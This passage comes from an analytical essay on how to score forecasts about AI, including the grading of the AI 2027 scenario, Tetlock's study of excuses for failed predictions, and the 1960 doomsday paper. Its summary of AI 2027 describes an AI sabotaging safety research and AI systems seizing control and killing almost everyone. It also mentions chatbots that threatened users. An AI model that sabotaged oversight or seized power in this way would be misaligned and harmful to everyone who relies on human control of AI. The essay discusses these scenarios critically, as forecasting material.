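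The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of four kinds of risk from its models. OpenAI raised three of the ratings, and the median forecasts had given those increases probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30%. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI removed the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody could score that question.

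People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the forecasting tests as people who expected them later (p = 0.39). Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree on next year's AI test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. One takes them as a sign that machines will soon do all work, while the other thinks they are a poor guide to performance in real jobs. A year of test results can't settle that disagreement, which is consistent with how poorly such questions performed in the adversarial collaboration.

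Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The share of ranges that contained it ran from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. The average over the seven measures was 77%, close to the intended 80%, but it combines ranges that were too narrow on revenue with some that were too wide on the tests.

AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts for 31 December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue is $110 billion. Reuters in August 2026 and Axios in September, both citing unnamed sources, reported annualised revenue of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and near $70 billion for OpenAI. If these reports are right, the total has already passed her median but is well below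 her 80th percentile of $300 billion.

She also forecasts extreme outcomes, giving a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research and development by that date and a 0.5% chance that humans will have irrecoverably lost control of some AI systems. She says most of the 0.5% depends on the automation happening by the middle of the year. If all of it did, the chance of losing control would be 5% with automation and zero without it. The automation question would then be worth about 37% of the maximum, far more than anything in the conditional trees study.

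Whether AI research has been automated is also very hard to settle. Cotra would count it as automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. No company will run that experiment, so judges would have to guess. Question writers often have to choose between an informative indicator and one that everybody can check.

### A test that needs no outcome

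*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) introduces a test that uses only the sequence of probabilities a forecaster has stated, so evaluators can use it before the outcome is known.

A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of those she might hold later, so nobody who knows only what she knows should be able to predict her revisions. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. One test is whether the size and direction of the next revision depend on the current forecast. Forecasters are clinging to their first opinion if high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, and overreacting if high ones tend to fall and low ones to rise. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this test to language models' forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions.

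Augenblick and Rabin compare the movement of a series of forecasts, which is the sum of its squared changes, with its fall in uncertainty. The uncertainty at probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the Brier score an honest forecaster expects. For a consistent forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

A person forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, her forecast drops to 0%, a movement (squared change) of 1/16. If it is heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each case has a probability of one half, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

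The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from *p* to *q*, then

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because the forecaster already knows *p*, and *q* equals *p* on average. This holds for any kind of news, so a judge can apply the result without knowing what the news meant.

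Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified, and people whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same measure and treats the time left until a question settles as a guide to how strong the news is. If the pattern in its title holds for AI, forecasters will overreact most when the deadline is far away and each piece of news is weak evidence.

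The test is unreliable for annihilation because nobody can collect forecasts from the futures where it happens. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster with a constant hazard and a 20% chance by the end of 2030 lowers her forecast to 15.4%, 10.6%, 5.4% and then 0%. Her movement is about 0.01, compared with a starting uncertainty of 0.16, so she looks far too stubborn. The missing movement is in the futures where annihilation happens and her forecast jumps to 100%. If humanity survives, anyone who starts below 50% and only ever lowers her estimate will appear to have moved too little, even if her forecasts were honest. Someone who starts at 90% with a constant hazard will appear to have moved too much, with a movement of about 0.28 against a starting uncertainty of 0.09.

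A single series of forecasts is seldom enough to judge a forecaster. A judge can't reject a series for moving too little, because a long run of tiny steps may be reasonable. Too much movement is easier to detect, but the total has to be large. For a forecaster who starts at 10% on a question that eventually settles, Augenblick and Rabin's limit is a total movement of 1.64, which a consistent person would exceed less than 5% of the time. Each swing between 10% and 20% adds 0.01, so someone who made one every month would need almost 14 years to reach the limit.

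Few published series of AI forecasts allow the test. A series of expected dates, such as those for the arrival of human-level AI, can be tested only if the forecaster also publishes how uncertain each date was. The same is true of expected benchmark scores. Epoch AI says that the median FrontierMath forecast went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it after OpenAI announced its o3 model. That looks like a slight overreaction, but the test can't confirm it.

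The superforecasters in the conditional trees study gave probabilities twice. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one went from 0.1% to 0.4%, another went from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five didn't change. Because their uncertainty rose, any movement would count as excessive on a strict reading. But the total movement was about 0.001, and Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on a collection with total movement below 3. The two increases were also unremarkable, since a consistent forecaster can have up to a one in four chance of seeing an estimate quadruple.

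Ordinary AI questions would provide the data much sooner. A question that starts at 50% produces a movement of 0.25 on average by the time it resolves, so a dozen of them would produce a total of 3. It would take about 300 questions that start at 1% to reach the same total.

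## Grading a detailed scenario against events: AI 2027

A detailed scenario gives readers many events to check before its ending comes due. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had left OpenAI the year before. His co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and that concrete predictions would let people work out years later who had been right. They have since graded the scenario twice.

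### The story and its two endings

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and the AI systems it builds.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or add up a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres yet and trains Agent-1, which is good at AI research |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50% |
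| Mid-2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and the stock market has risen 30% in the year |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms, and China steals the company's model |
| Rest of 2027 | AI takes over coding, then research, and becomes better than people at every mental task |

An employee then leaks signs that the newest system is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, development continues. The AI systems build successors that share their goals, come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to safer methods, and its AI ends up with the goals its makers intended. Even this ending is not a utopia,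 and Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), expected power to end up by default with a few dozen technology bosses and American officials.

Lifland explained these choices to the podcaster Daniel Filan in August 2026, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The authors thought the race ending was more likely, but they wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which a pause of two or three months was not enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a version that seemed realistic.

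Lifland accepts that detail makes a story less likely to come true, but he values it because it gives other people something specific to dispute. The authors therefore tried to choose the most likely version of the major developments, such as when AI would automate research and whether it would share human aims, and then added details, each of which they considered unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story.

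Choosing the most likely event at every step can leave out surprises that are likely over the whole period. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. A writer who always picks the likelier option will describe three years without an extraordinary event, though the chance of at least one is about two in three. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably includes too few surprises.

Durations have the same problem, as commenters pointed out under *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review. A step can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six months and a 20% chance of taking a year. The most likely durations add up to 15 months, but the average total is 28.5 months, and the chance that all five steps take three months is only 3%. One of the scenario's authors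 replied that they had picked 2027 directly, as the most likely single year for AI to surpass human programmers. For the rest of the plot, they had partly chosen whatever felt most likely at each point.

Because the authors' medians were later than 2027, Alexander suggested reading the story as what "an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like".

### A pace for each number

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) separated the scenario's claims about 2025 into numerical and descriptive ones. For each numerical claim, they estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real events divided by the speed the scenario described. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

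One can calculate such a multiplier from how far something has moved by a given date. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. By the authors' count it reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a pace of about 0.2. One can also compare how long something took. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after the start. OpenAI reached it in October, after six or seven months, a pace between a third and a half. Lifland has since put the figure at 44%.

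The authors then grouped the multipliers by category and took the mean or median of the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, which they summarise as roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Using the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which was mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. That preference is reasonable, but the choice of method alone lowers the grade by ten to twenty points.

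| Measure | Pace in the February 2026 grading |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | about 0.2, by the calculation above |
| OpenAI's valuation | 0.44 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue ($20 billion against a predicted $18 billion) | about 1.16 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI ("uplift") | 0.17 |
| Compute | mostly about 1, with doubt about the largest training run |

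The revenue figure comes from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation together averaged 80%.

The coding-task measure has two multipliers because the authors had two curves. Progress is slightly ahead of the curve from their April 2025 forecasting model. The graph they published showed a steeper curve because of an error, and progress is a third slower than that curve predicted. Their newer model would have given a result in between. An outside grader should use the published graph because it was the only one readers could see, and because authors who may correct a forecast after seeing the result will tend to find the errors that lowered their score.

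The uplift figure caused the most confusion. The blog Second Thoughts called uplift the most important part of the forecast and reported that it had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that their estimate of the starting point had changed. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose they thought in April 2025 that AI made research 1.2 times as fast, and expected 1.5 times by the end of the year. Later studies persuade them that the starting figure was really 1.05, and in December they estimate 1.25. Uplift has then risen by 0.05 of the expected 0.3 if measured from the original estimate, a pace of 17%, but by 0.2 if measured from the corrected one, a pace of 67%. Kokotajlo and Lifland used their original estimate, which was the stricter choice.

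Nobody can observe uplift directly, though. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites a METR study that found AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, and a survey of Anthropic's staff whose answers averaged 4 times. METR thought its own figures were too low, and Lifland and his coauthors suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate.

The last step moves the remaining dates. The story starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, so

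new date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) / pace

The authors applied this rule to the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the story fits into 2027. They did not calculate the final column below, which applies the same rule to the race ending, assuming a date of mid-2030.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence | Extinction in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
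| 100% | start of 2027 | end of 2027 | mid-2030 |
| 90% | early 2027 | spring 2028 | early 2031 |
| 75% | mid-2027 | late 2028 | spring 2032 |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 | spring 2033 |
| 58% | spring 2028 | end of 2029 | 2034 |

At any of the graded paces, the story's annihilation comes after 2030. The rule assumes a constant speed, but in the story AI starts to accelerate its own development. AI 2027 called it plausible that the events of 2027 would go up to five times slower or faster than described. In February its authors also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which moved their version of the 65% line to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

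A pace of 65% is close to what Kokotajlo, the lead author, expected when he published. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase was then 2028, a year later than in the story. If the 1.75 years from publication to the start of 2027 took 2.75 years instead, events would move at 64% of the story's pace. So the result counts against the story's dates but hardly against Kokotajlo's own forecast.

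### Grading the descriptions

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the claims without numbers sentence by sentence and judged most of them to be on schedule. They counted the prediction of clumsy personal assistants in mid-2025 as correct, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which few people used even though OpenAI advertised it with a film of it booking a trip. They also counted the claim that AI could help terrorists design biological weapons, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official ratings of that danger. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they now estimate the real lead at two months at most.

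Some grades depend on interpretation. In AI 2027, incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened users or told them to die, have stopped by late 2025. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a possible counterexample but leave it undecided, because users had partly provoked it and a footnote had excluded provoked behaviour. They admit that their long passage on how companies train AI was already true when they published it. Counting correct sentences would still give them credit for it. One reader asked how they could grade the size of the leading company's lead without naming the company.

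No one can yet grade the claims that matter most to AI 2027's endings either. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo observed that no one can test whether a model shares human aims until something goes badly wrong.

### The second grading

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the method. At 75% of that pace, a company would develop an "automated coder" in mid-2027. They define an automated coder as AI so good that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it to write code. Kokotajlo gave the result little weight and moved his own forecast forward by one month because of it.

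The two gradings measure slightly different things. For the second, the authors dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and split uplift into a public and an internal figure. Removing old items makes sense for estimating the current speed of AI progress, but a grader judging the scenario as a forecast has to keep them, because a prediction that failed in 2025 remains a failure. Dropping the benchmarks probably raised the grade, and dropping compute probably lowered it. To show how much of the rise from 65% came from events, the authors would have to publish the August figure calculated under the February rules.

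The largest numerical miss in August was public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen to measure it. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on a copy of their post said he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One of the authors answered that public awareness doesn't make AI advance faster or slower, so perhaps it should not count towards the pace at all. That seems right for estimating dates, but the miss still belongs in the scenario's record.

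The authors called the scenario's description of early 2026 very accurate and the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects. They also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by that point in the story. Their verdict on China's lag shows how loosely a description can be graded. In the story, Chinese systems are about six months behind. One copy of the August post puts the real gap at about seven months and calls the prediction basically right, while another puts it at four months and calls it close. Both verdicts are defensible, but nobody had said in advance how large an error would count as wrong.

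By early October 2026 the AI Futures Project had published no newer grading. Revenue has continued to run ahead of the scenario. AI 2027 projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If press reports are accurate, Anthropic and OpenAI have both already passed that.

### Outside assessments

*Checking in on AI-2027* covered the first forecasts in October 2025 and concluded that they had come true weeks late rather than months. Other people graded the same forecast for SWE-bench Verified very differently:

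| Grader | What they counted | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | 74.5% by mid-2025 | about 0.2 |
| *Checking in on AI-2027* | 82% on 29 September, five months after publication instead of four | 0.8 |
| A commenter on that post | a gain of 12 points in six months, where the forecast implied 15 in five | 0.67 |

The 82% came from a system that made several attempts at each problem in parallel and chose among them. The commenter doubted that this should count, because the attempts might cost more than paying a person. The forecast did not cover this.

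The review also used a newer version of OSWorld, a test of computer use, than the one in the forecast. It isn't obvious which version is easier, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new, while OpenAI's Operator scored lower on the new version, with 31% compared with 38%. A system reached 70% on the new version on 3 October, above the 65% forecast for the summer. The commenter estimated that the best result on the old version was about 56%.

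Another commenter said that even a committed sceptic would hardly have been further off. The reviewer wished that someone had published a slower timeline with numbers for comparison. No slow scenario with the same measures seems to exist, but the AI Digest survey, which opened a few months before *AI 2027* came out, is a partial substitute. The scenario's footnotes give its forecasts for these three tests for early 2026.

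| Test | No change since the survey opened | Survey median for end of 2025 | *AI 2027*, early 2026 | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 80% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 85% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.13 |

*AI 2027* came closer on the first two tests and the survey on the third. The comparison is rough because *AI 2027* drew on a few more months of results and had a slightly later deadline. It suggests that *AI 2027* was about as accurate on benchmarks as a few hundred interested people, and more accurate than anyone who assumed no progress. *AI 2027* did much better than the survey on revenue, forecasting $18 billion for the leading company alone, while the median survey respondent expected $16 billion for three companies together.

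### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting chatbots that reason step by step, models that use more computing power on each answer, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. It also says the scenario got many things wrong. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions. The scenario predicted the chip export controls for mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come.

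Both dated errors were too slow. By the *AI 2027* team's method, the export controls came at more than twice the pace of the 2021 scenario, and the Diplomacy result at about three times. The same forecaster was too slow on these points in 2021 and too fast in 2025, so his first record gives no reason to correct his second in either direction. Two events are also weak evidence for any correction, and Alexander, who picked them, was already working with the forecaster on *AI 2027* when he wrote his assessment. Nobody seems to have graded the whole 2021 text claim by claim.

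It is also unclear how much of the success was Kokotajlo's own. He recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the post seemed about right at the time. If so, the post should be judged against what well-informed insiders expected, even though it looks prophetic to the general public.

The 2021 scenario also ends in 2026, before the part that is hard to forecast. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to human-level AI but, as he put it on behalf of the AI Futures Project, "chickened out." His record therefore covers years in which AI improved along existing trends, but not yet a period when AI speeds up its own development, as it does in the dramatic chapters of *AI 2027*.

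### What the pace leaves out

Whether events move at 65% or 100% of the scenario's pace has no bearing on which ending is more likely. The two endings share every chapter up to the committee's vote, so all the claims graded so far are equally probable under both, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Lifland says the authors gave different probabilities for how things would end, and a single story can't convey them.

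Whether the early chapters support the later ones depends on what doubters expected. One sceptic, commenting on the 2025 review, said he disagrees with the scenario only from the start of 2027, when Agent-2 largely takes over AI research. *AI 2027* similarly describes its forecasts up to 2026 as mostly extending straight lines on compute, algorithms and test scores, and calls everything after that much less predictable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example of forecasters who differ over how much test scores reveal.

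Early events still give some evidence about which view is right. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, so high scores should favour their view a little. The blog Second Thoughts had written that the explosive and gradual views do not diverge until AI reaches a very advanced level. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this means nobody can learn anything before then, and the blog changed the sentence to "do not diverge much". If a reader gives the explosive story a 10% chance and thinks it made the events of 2025 and 2026 1.2 times as probable as the gradual story did, those events should raise her estimate to about 12%.

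One future in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* tells a more gradual story. It begins in mid-2025 with companies releasing better and better reasoning models, but firms need a lot of customisation, security checks and training to use them, so the benefits arrive slowly. A grader working sentence by sentence could have marked most of that correct too. But in the same story private funding for huge new training centres dries up, and the grader would have marked that wrong, since revenue and compute have grown about as fast as in *AI 2027* or faster. The two stories differ most on money, so for now money is a better test between them than whether agents are clumsy.

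The authors also graded themselves. They were not obviously lenient, since they preferred the lower of their two averages and kept a harsh figure for uplift. But they could see the results when they decided which claims to count, which curve to use, how to form the categories and when to retire a prediction.

### A better procedure

Most of these disputes would disappear if *AI 2027* included a list of checkable claims with resolution criteria for each, including a rule for handling revised benchmarks. Its numbers are scattered across the text, footnotes and a moving dashboard. For example, the dashboard gives OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as $35 billion, while the February 2026 grading gives $55 billion as an annual rate at the end of the year. A third figure, $45 billion, appears in a user-created prediction market on Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*

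Each claim also needs a probability. The Manifold market provides some, although they come from traders instead of the authors. One copy of the market gives 70% to the $45 billion in revenue, 62% to a shift in the mainstream view of AI, 48% to AI doing everything taught in a computer science degree, 28% to a public model trained with about fifty times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2025, and 9% to China nationalising AI research. Together, these probabilities imply that about two of the five claims will come true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a simpler design, choosing in each of five fields one task that AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance.

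Outsiders should do the grading. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the annual report's own forecasts. It takes sensible precautions by never editing the wording, publishing a reason for each verdict, and warning readers to be suspicious of the verdict "partial". It recorded two hits, five partials and three misses for the ten predictions from 2025, so the success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how a reader treats the partials. Outside graders would ideally not know whose claims they were judging. An organiser could replace "OpenBrain" with "the leading company" and shuffle the claims with those from a rival scenario, though graders who follow AI would still recognise some of them.

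The organiser then scores the scenario alongside a simple baseline and the rival forecast, without dropping any claims from the list. The rival forecast should come from someone who expects slow progress and gives probabilities for the same claims at the same time. If the authors also followed Hickman's advice and said in advance what would change their minds, that would settle most arguments about whether accurate early predictions support the later chapters.

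Here is the procedure with five claims taken or adapted from *AI 2027*. The outcomes are real, but the probabilities are invented.

| Claim | Outcome | Scenario's authors | Slow rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by the end of August 2025 | No | 50% | 15% |
| OSWorld reaches 65% by the end of August 2025 | No | 50% | 15% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by the end of June 2025 | No | 40% | 10% |
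| Its annualised revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | Yes | 50% | 10% |
| A leading company raises its rating of biological risk by the end of 2025 | Yes | 80% | 30% |
| **Average Brier score** | | **0.19** | **0.27** |

Assigning 50% to every claim gives a Brier score of 0.25, which AI 2027 beats and the rival doesn't. By the log score, the results were about three times as likely under AI 2027's probabilities as under the rival's. The rival was right to doubt the three claims that failed, but lost more by being too sure that revenue would stay low.

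Without probabilities, a reader would see only that two of the five claims came true. If AI 2027 had been a flat prediction with 90% on every claim, the same outcomes would have given it a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the rival's.

One lenient verdict can also change the result greatly. Suppose a grader who admires the scenario counts the OSWorld claim as true because a system came within three points of the target a month after the deadline. The authors' score stays the same because they gave the claim a 50% chance. The rival's score worsens from 0.27 to 0.41, and the odds in the authors' favour rise from 3:1 to about 17:1.

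## When the date passes: moved dates, unmet conditions and heeded warnings

When a deadline passes without the predicted utopia or annihilation, forecasters seldom say they were simply wrong. More often they say that only the timing was off, that it nearly happened, that the conditions for it were never met, or that people heeded the warning. Any of these explanations can be true, but whether one should count in the forecaster's favour depends on what the forecaster said before the date.

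### How experts explain a failed prediction

Philip Tetlock studied such explanations in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected predictions from specialists in politics and economics and went back to them once the outcome was known. He lists seven common defences, including bad timing, the near miss and unmet conditions. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost worked. Some experts also said they had made the right mistake, because it is safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one.

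Tetlock found that experts used these defences one-sidedly, though he did not claim that the defences were always false. Experts whose predictions had failed were much more willing to say that history had nearly gone the other way than experts whose predictions had come true. He had also asked experts beforehand how likely an event was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He used their answers to calculate how much the result should change their minds. Experts who had been wrong changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own estimates.

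A defence deserves credit if the forecaster committed to it before anyone knew the result.

| Defence | What the forecaster should have stated before the date |
|---|---|
| Only the timing was wrong | Probabilities for later dates as well as for the deadline |
| It nearly happened | Which events would count as near misses, and how likely they were |
| The conditions were not met | The condition, a way to judge it, and the probability that it would hold |
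| People heeded the warning | Which action would lower the risk, by how much, and how likely people were to take it |

The forecast of an earthquake at Parkfield, California, was wrong only in its timing. Pielke (2026) recounts in *Doomsday Friday* that seismologists gave a 95% probability that one would strike within a period ending in January 1993, and none did. The earthquake came in September 2004. The forecast had left only 5% for a later earthquake or none at all, so its log score is −3.0, whereas a forecast of 60% would have scored −0.92.

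A near miss can be good evidence if forecasters gave it probabilities in advance. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 50% chance that a company will lose control of an AI system for a week by 2030, and a sceptic gives 10%. If it happens, the incident favours the worried forecaster by 5 to 1, even if nobody dies. Without those numbers, the worried forecaster would call the incident a narrow escape, and the sceptic would call it proof that people can regain control.

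### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

On 4 November 1960 the journal Science published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had over the previous two millennia.

Models of animal populations usually assume that growth slows as crowding increases. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster. If the growth rate is proportional to the population *N*, then

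d*N*/d*t* = *aN*², which gives *N* = 1 / (*a*(*T* − *t*))

and *N* becomes infinite at time *T*. They fitted a slightly more flexible version to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the predicted population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each time the number of years left halves, the predicted population doubles. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about 30 years in 1960, five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

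The curve did well for three decades. According to Pielke, it gave 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were 3 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, a total the world had passed by 1987. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) notes that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the curve's accuracy began to falter around 1993. For 2020 the curve gave 26.6 billion, more than three times the actual population.

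The theory's failure was visible in the growth rate long before it was visible in the population totals. The theory's central claim was that the growth rate would keep rising, but it peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The curve's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, so from late 1983 it required growth above that peak, and by 1993 it required 3%. Yet in 1987 Science published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appears in Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*.

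A supporter of the formula could use several of the defences in the table. The paper gave its date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so they could wait until the middle of 2032. But with doomsday moved to the end of that margin and the rest unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion people today, and there are about 8.3 billion. A supporter could also refit the formula. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday near 2100 still fits the history reasonably well with a different exponent. A forecaster who may refit the curve after each failure can always say that only the timing was wrong.

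The defence that the condition was not met is stronger, because the 1960 paper printed the condition directly under its title. Von Foerster and his colleagues replied to their critics in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection is where a trend leads if it continues, and a forecast is a claim about what will happen. By that distinction, the slowdown in growth didn't refute them. However, they gave no probability that the trend would continue, and they had written in 1960 that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which sounds like a forecast.

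They could also claim that people had heeded them. They had called for cutting the birth rate by about half, and it is now slightly less than half the 1960 rate, as MacEachern says in Tribune Online's *Scientist reacts to 1960 article predicting world will end on November 13* (2026). But growth peaked only three years after the paper appeared, and smaller families are usually explained by contraception, women's education and jobs, and the move to cities. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The paper's remedy was a control mechanism that it called a "peoplo-stat", and the proposals it mentioned included heavy taxes on large families.

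Von Foerster may never have meant the date seriously. Cohen calls the choice of day, von Foerster's birthday, a joke. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the outset that he did not believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. It would be unfair to score him as though he had given the event a 100% probability, but he stated no other probability to score.

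### The review of Yudkowsky's early predictions

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, examined the record of a forecaster who certainly was serious. Eliezer Yudkowsky had just written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel thought that many people were adopting this view out of respect for him. His clearest examples are old:

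- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010, and expected people to misuse it.
- In 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel also discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to find a key insight and build an AI that rapidly improved itself. AI has since needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Because the prediction had no date, Garfinkel treats it as overconfident but not settled.

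In the 1999 essay, Yudkowsky argued that civilisation would eventually either create superintelligence or wipe itself out, and added, "It doesn't matter how long it takes". His main thesis would therefore stand even if neither had happened by 2010. The thesis can still be true, but a reader can't count it as a forecast that has survived a test.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked poor predictions by Yudkowsky and that a full survey would look better, which limits what his examples can show. Suppose a careful thinker who publishes for twenty years has an 80% chance of making at least two such failed predictions, and a careless one is certain to. Finding two then favours "careless" by only 1.25 to 1. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that he had not adequately defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve.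 He stood by the charge of a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He also rejected the comparison with a silly school essay, because few 20-year-olds found an organisation to prevent the extinction they foresee.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with clean records have often made no bold claims. He thought readers should treat Yudkowsky as a guide to which ideas to take seriously, adjust his probabilities for overconfidence, and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, countered that the probabilities matter for decisions. Preventing extinction by pandemic is worth only about a ten-thousandth as much if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but it keeps more than half its value if that probability is below 50%.

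Neither side would accept Yudkowsky's numbers as stated, so they disagree less about evaluating forecasts than it seems. Garfinkel also criticized how Yudkowsky dealt with his mistakes. Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003, but as far as Garfinkel knew, he attributed the error to being slow to see the danger of AI and did not present it as a reason to be less confident about the next dramatic technology.

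### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

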